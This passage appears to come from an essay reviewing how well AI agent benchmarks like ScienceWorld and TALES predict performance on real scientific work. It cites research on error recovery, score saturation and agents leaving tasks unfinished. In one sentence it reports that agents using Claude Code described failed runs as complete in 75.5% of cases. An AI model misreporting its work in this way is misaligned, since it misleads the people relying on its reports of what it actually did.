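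Mistakes also do little lasting harm in these environments. An invalid command in ScienceWorld doesn't use up a step, and an agent in *TALES* can start again. Zhu and colleagues compared a trained model with its untrained version in identical situations on a grid puzzle. The trained model chose the better action only 42.8% of the time, but 65.7% of the time just after a mistake. This suggests that much of what it gained from training was the ability to recover, which helps in these environments but would help much less if a mistake used up the only sample.

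Evidence from real research is more encouraging, although it comes from computing rather than laboratory work. In *Automating ML for Science* (2026), four agents tried to improve published machine-learning methods on 20 scientific problems. All four succeeded on average, with gains over the researchers' reproduction of the original methods ranging from 4.4% for GPT-5.4 to 10.4% for Claude Opus.

ScienceWorld scores would not have predicted that difference. GPT-5.4 averaged 95.2, and the five versions of Claude Opus in *TALES* averaged between 91.0 and 96.3. Two models are too few to establish a pattern, and the software around each model also differed. But the ten best models overall in *TALES* are within about six points of each other on ScienceWorld, so their order on it is unlikely to predict much.

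Agents have recurring trouble finishing realistic tasks. In *Automating ML for Science*, Gemini often failed to save its final model, so the researchers had to rerun the whole process to get a score. In *FrontierChallenge*, agents using Claude Code described the work as complete at the end of 75.5% of their failed runs. In Rupawalla's single-turn tasks, agents made the right main decision in 574 attempts but left required actions undone in 173 of them (30%). In 2022, models trained on exams could answer questions about what happens to ice on a stove but couldn't get the ice there. Current agents can do that, but a similar gap between knowledge and action has appeared in longer, more complicated tasks.

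None of these studies tested transfer directly by running the same agents in both a simulated laboratory and a real one. Such a test would need agents whose simulated scores differ widely, so ScienceWorld is no longer a good choice for comparing the leading models. DiscoveryWorld's harder tasks would probably work better, at least until agents can complete most of them.
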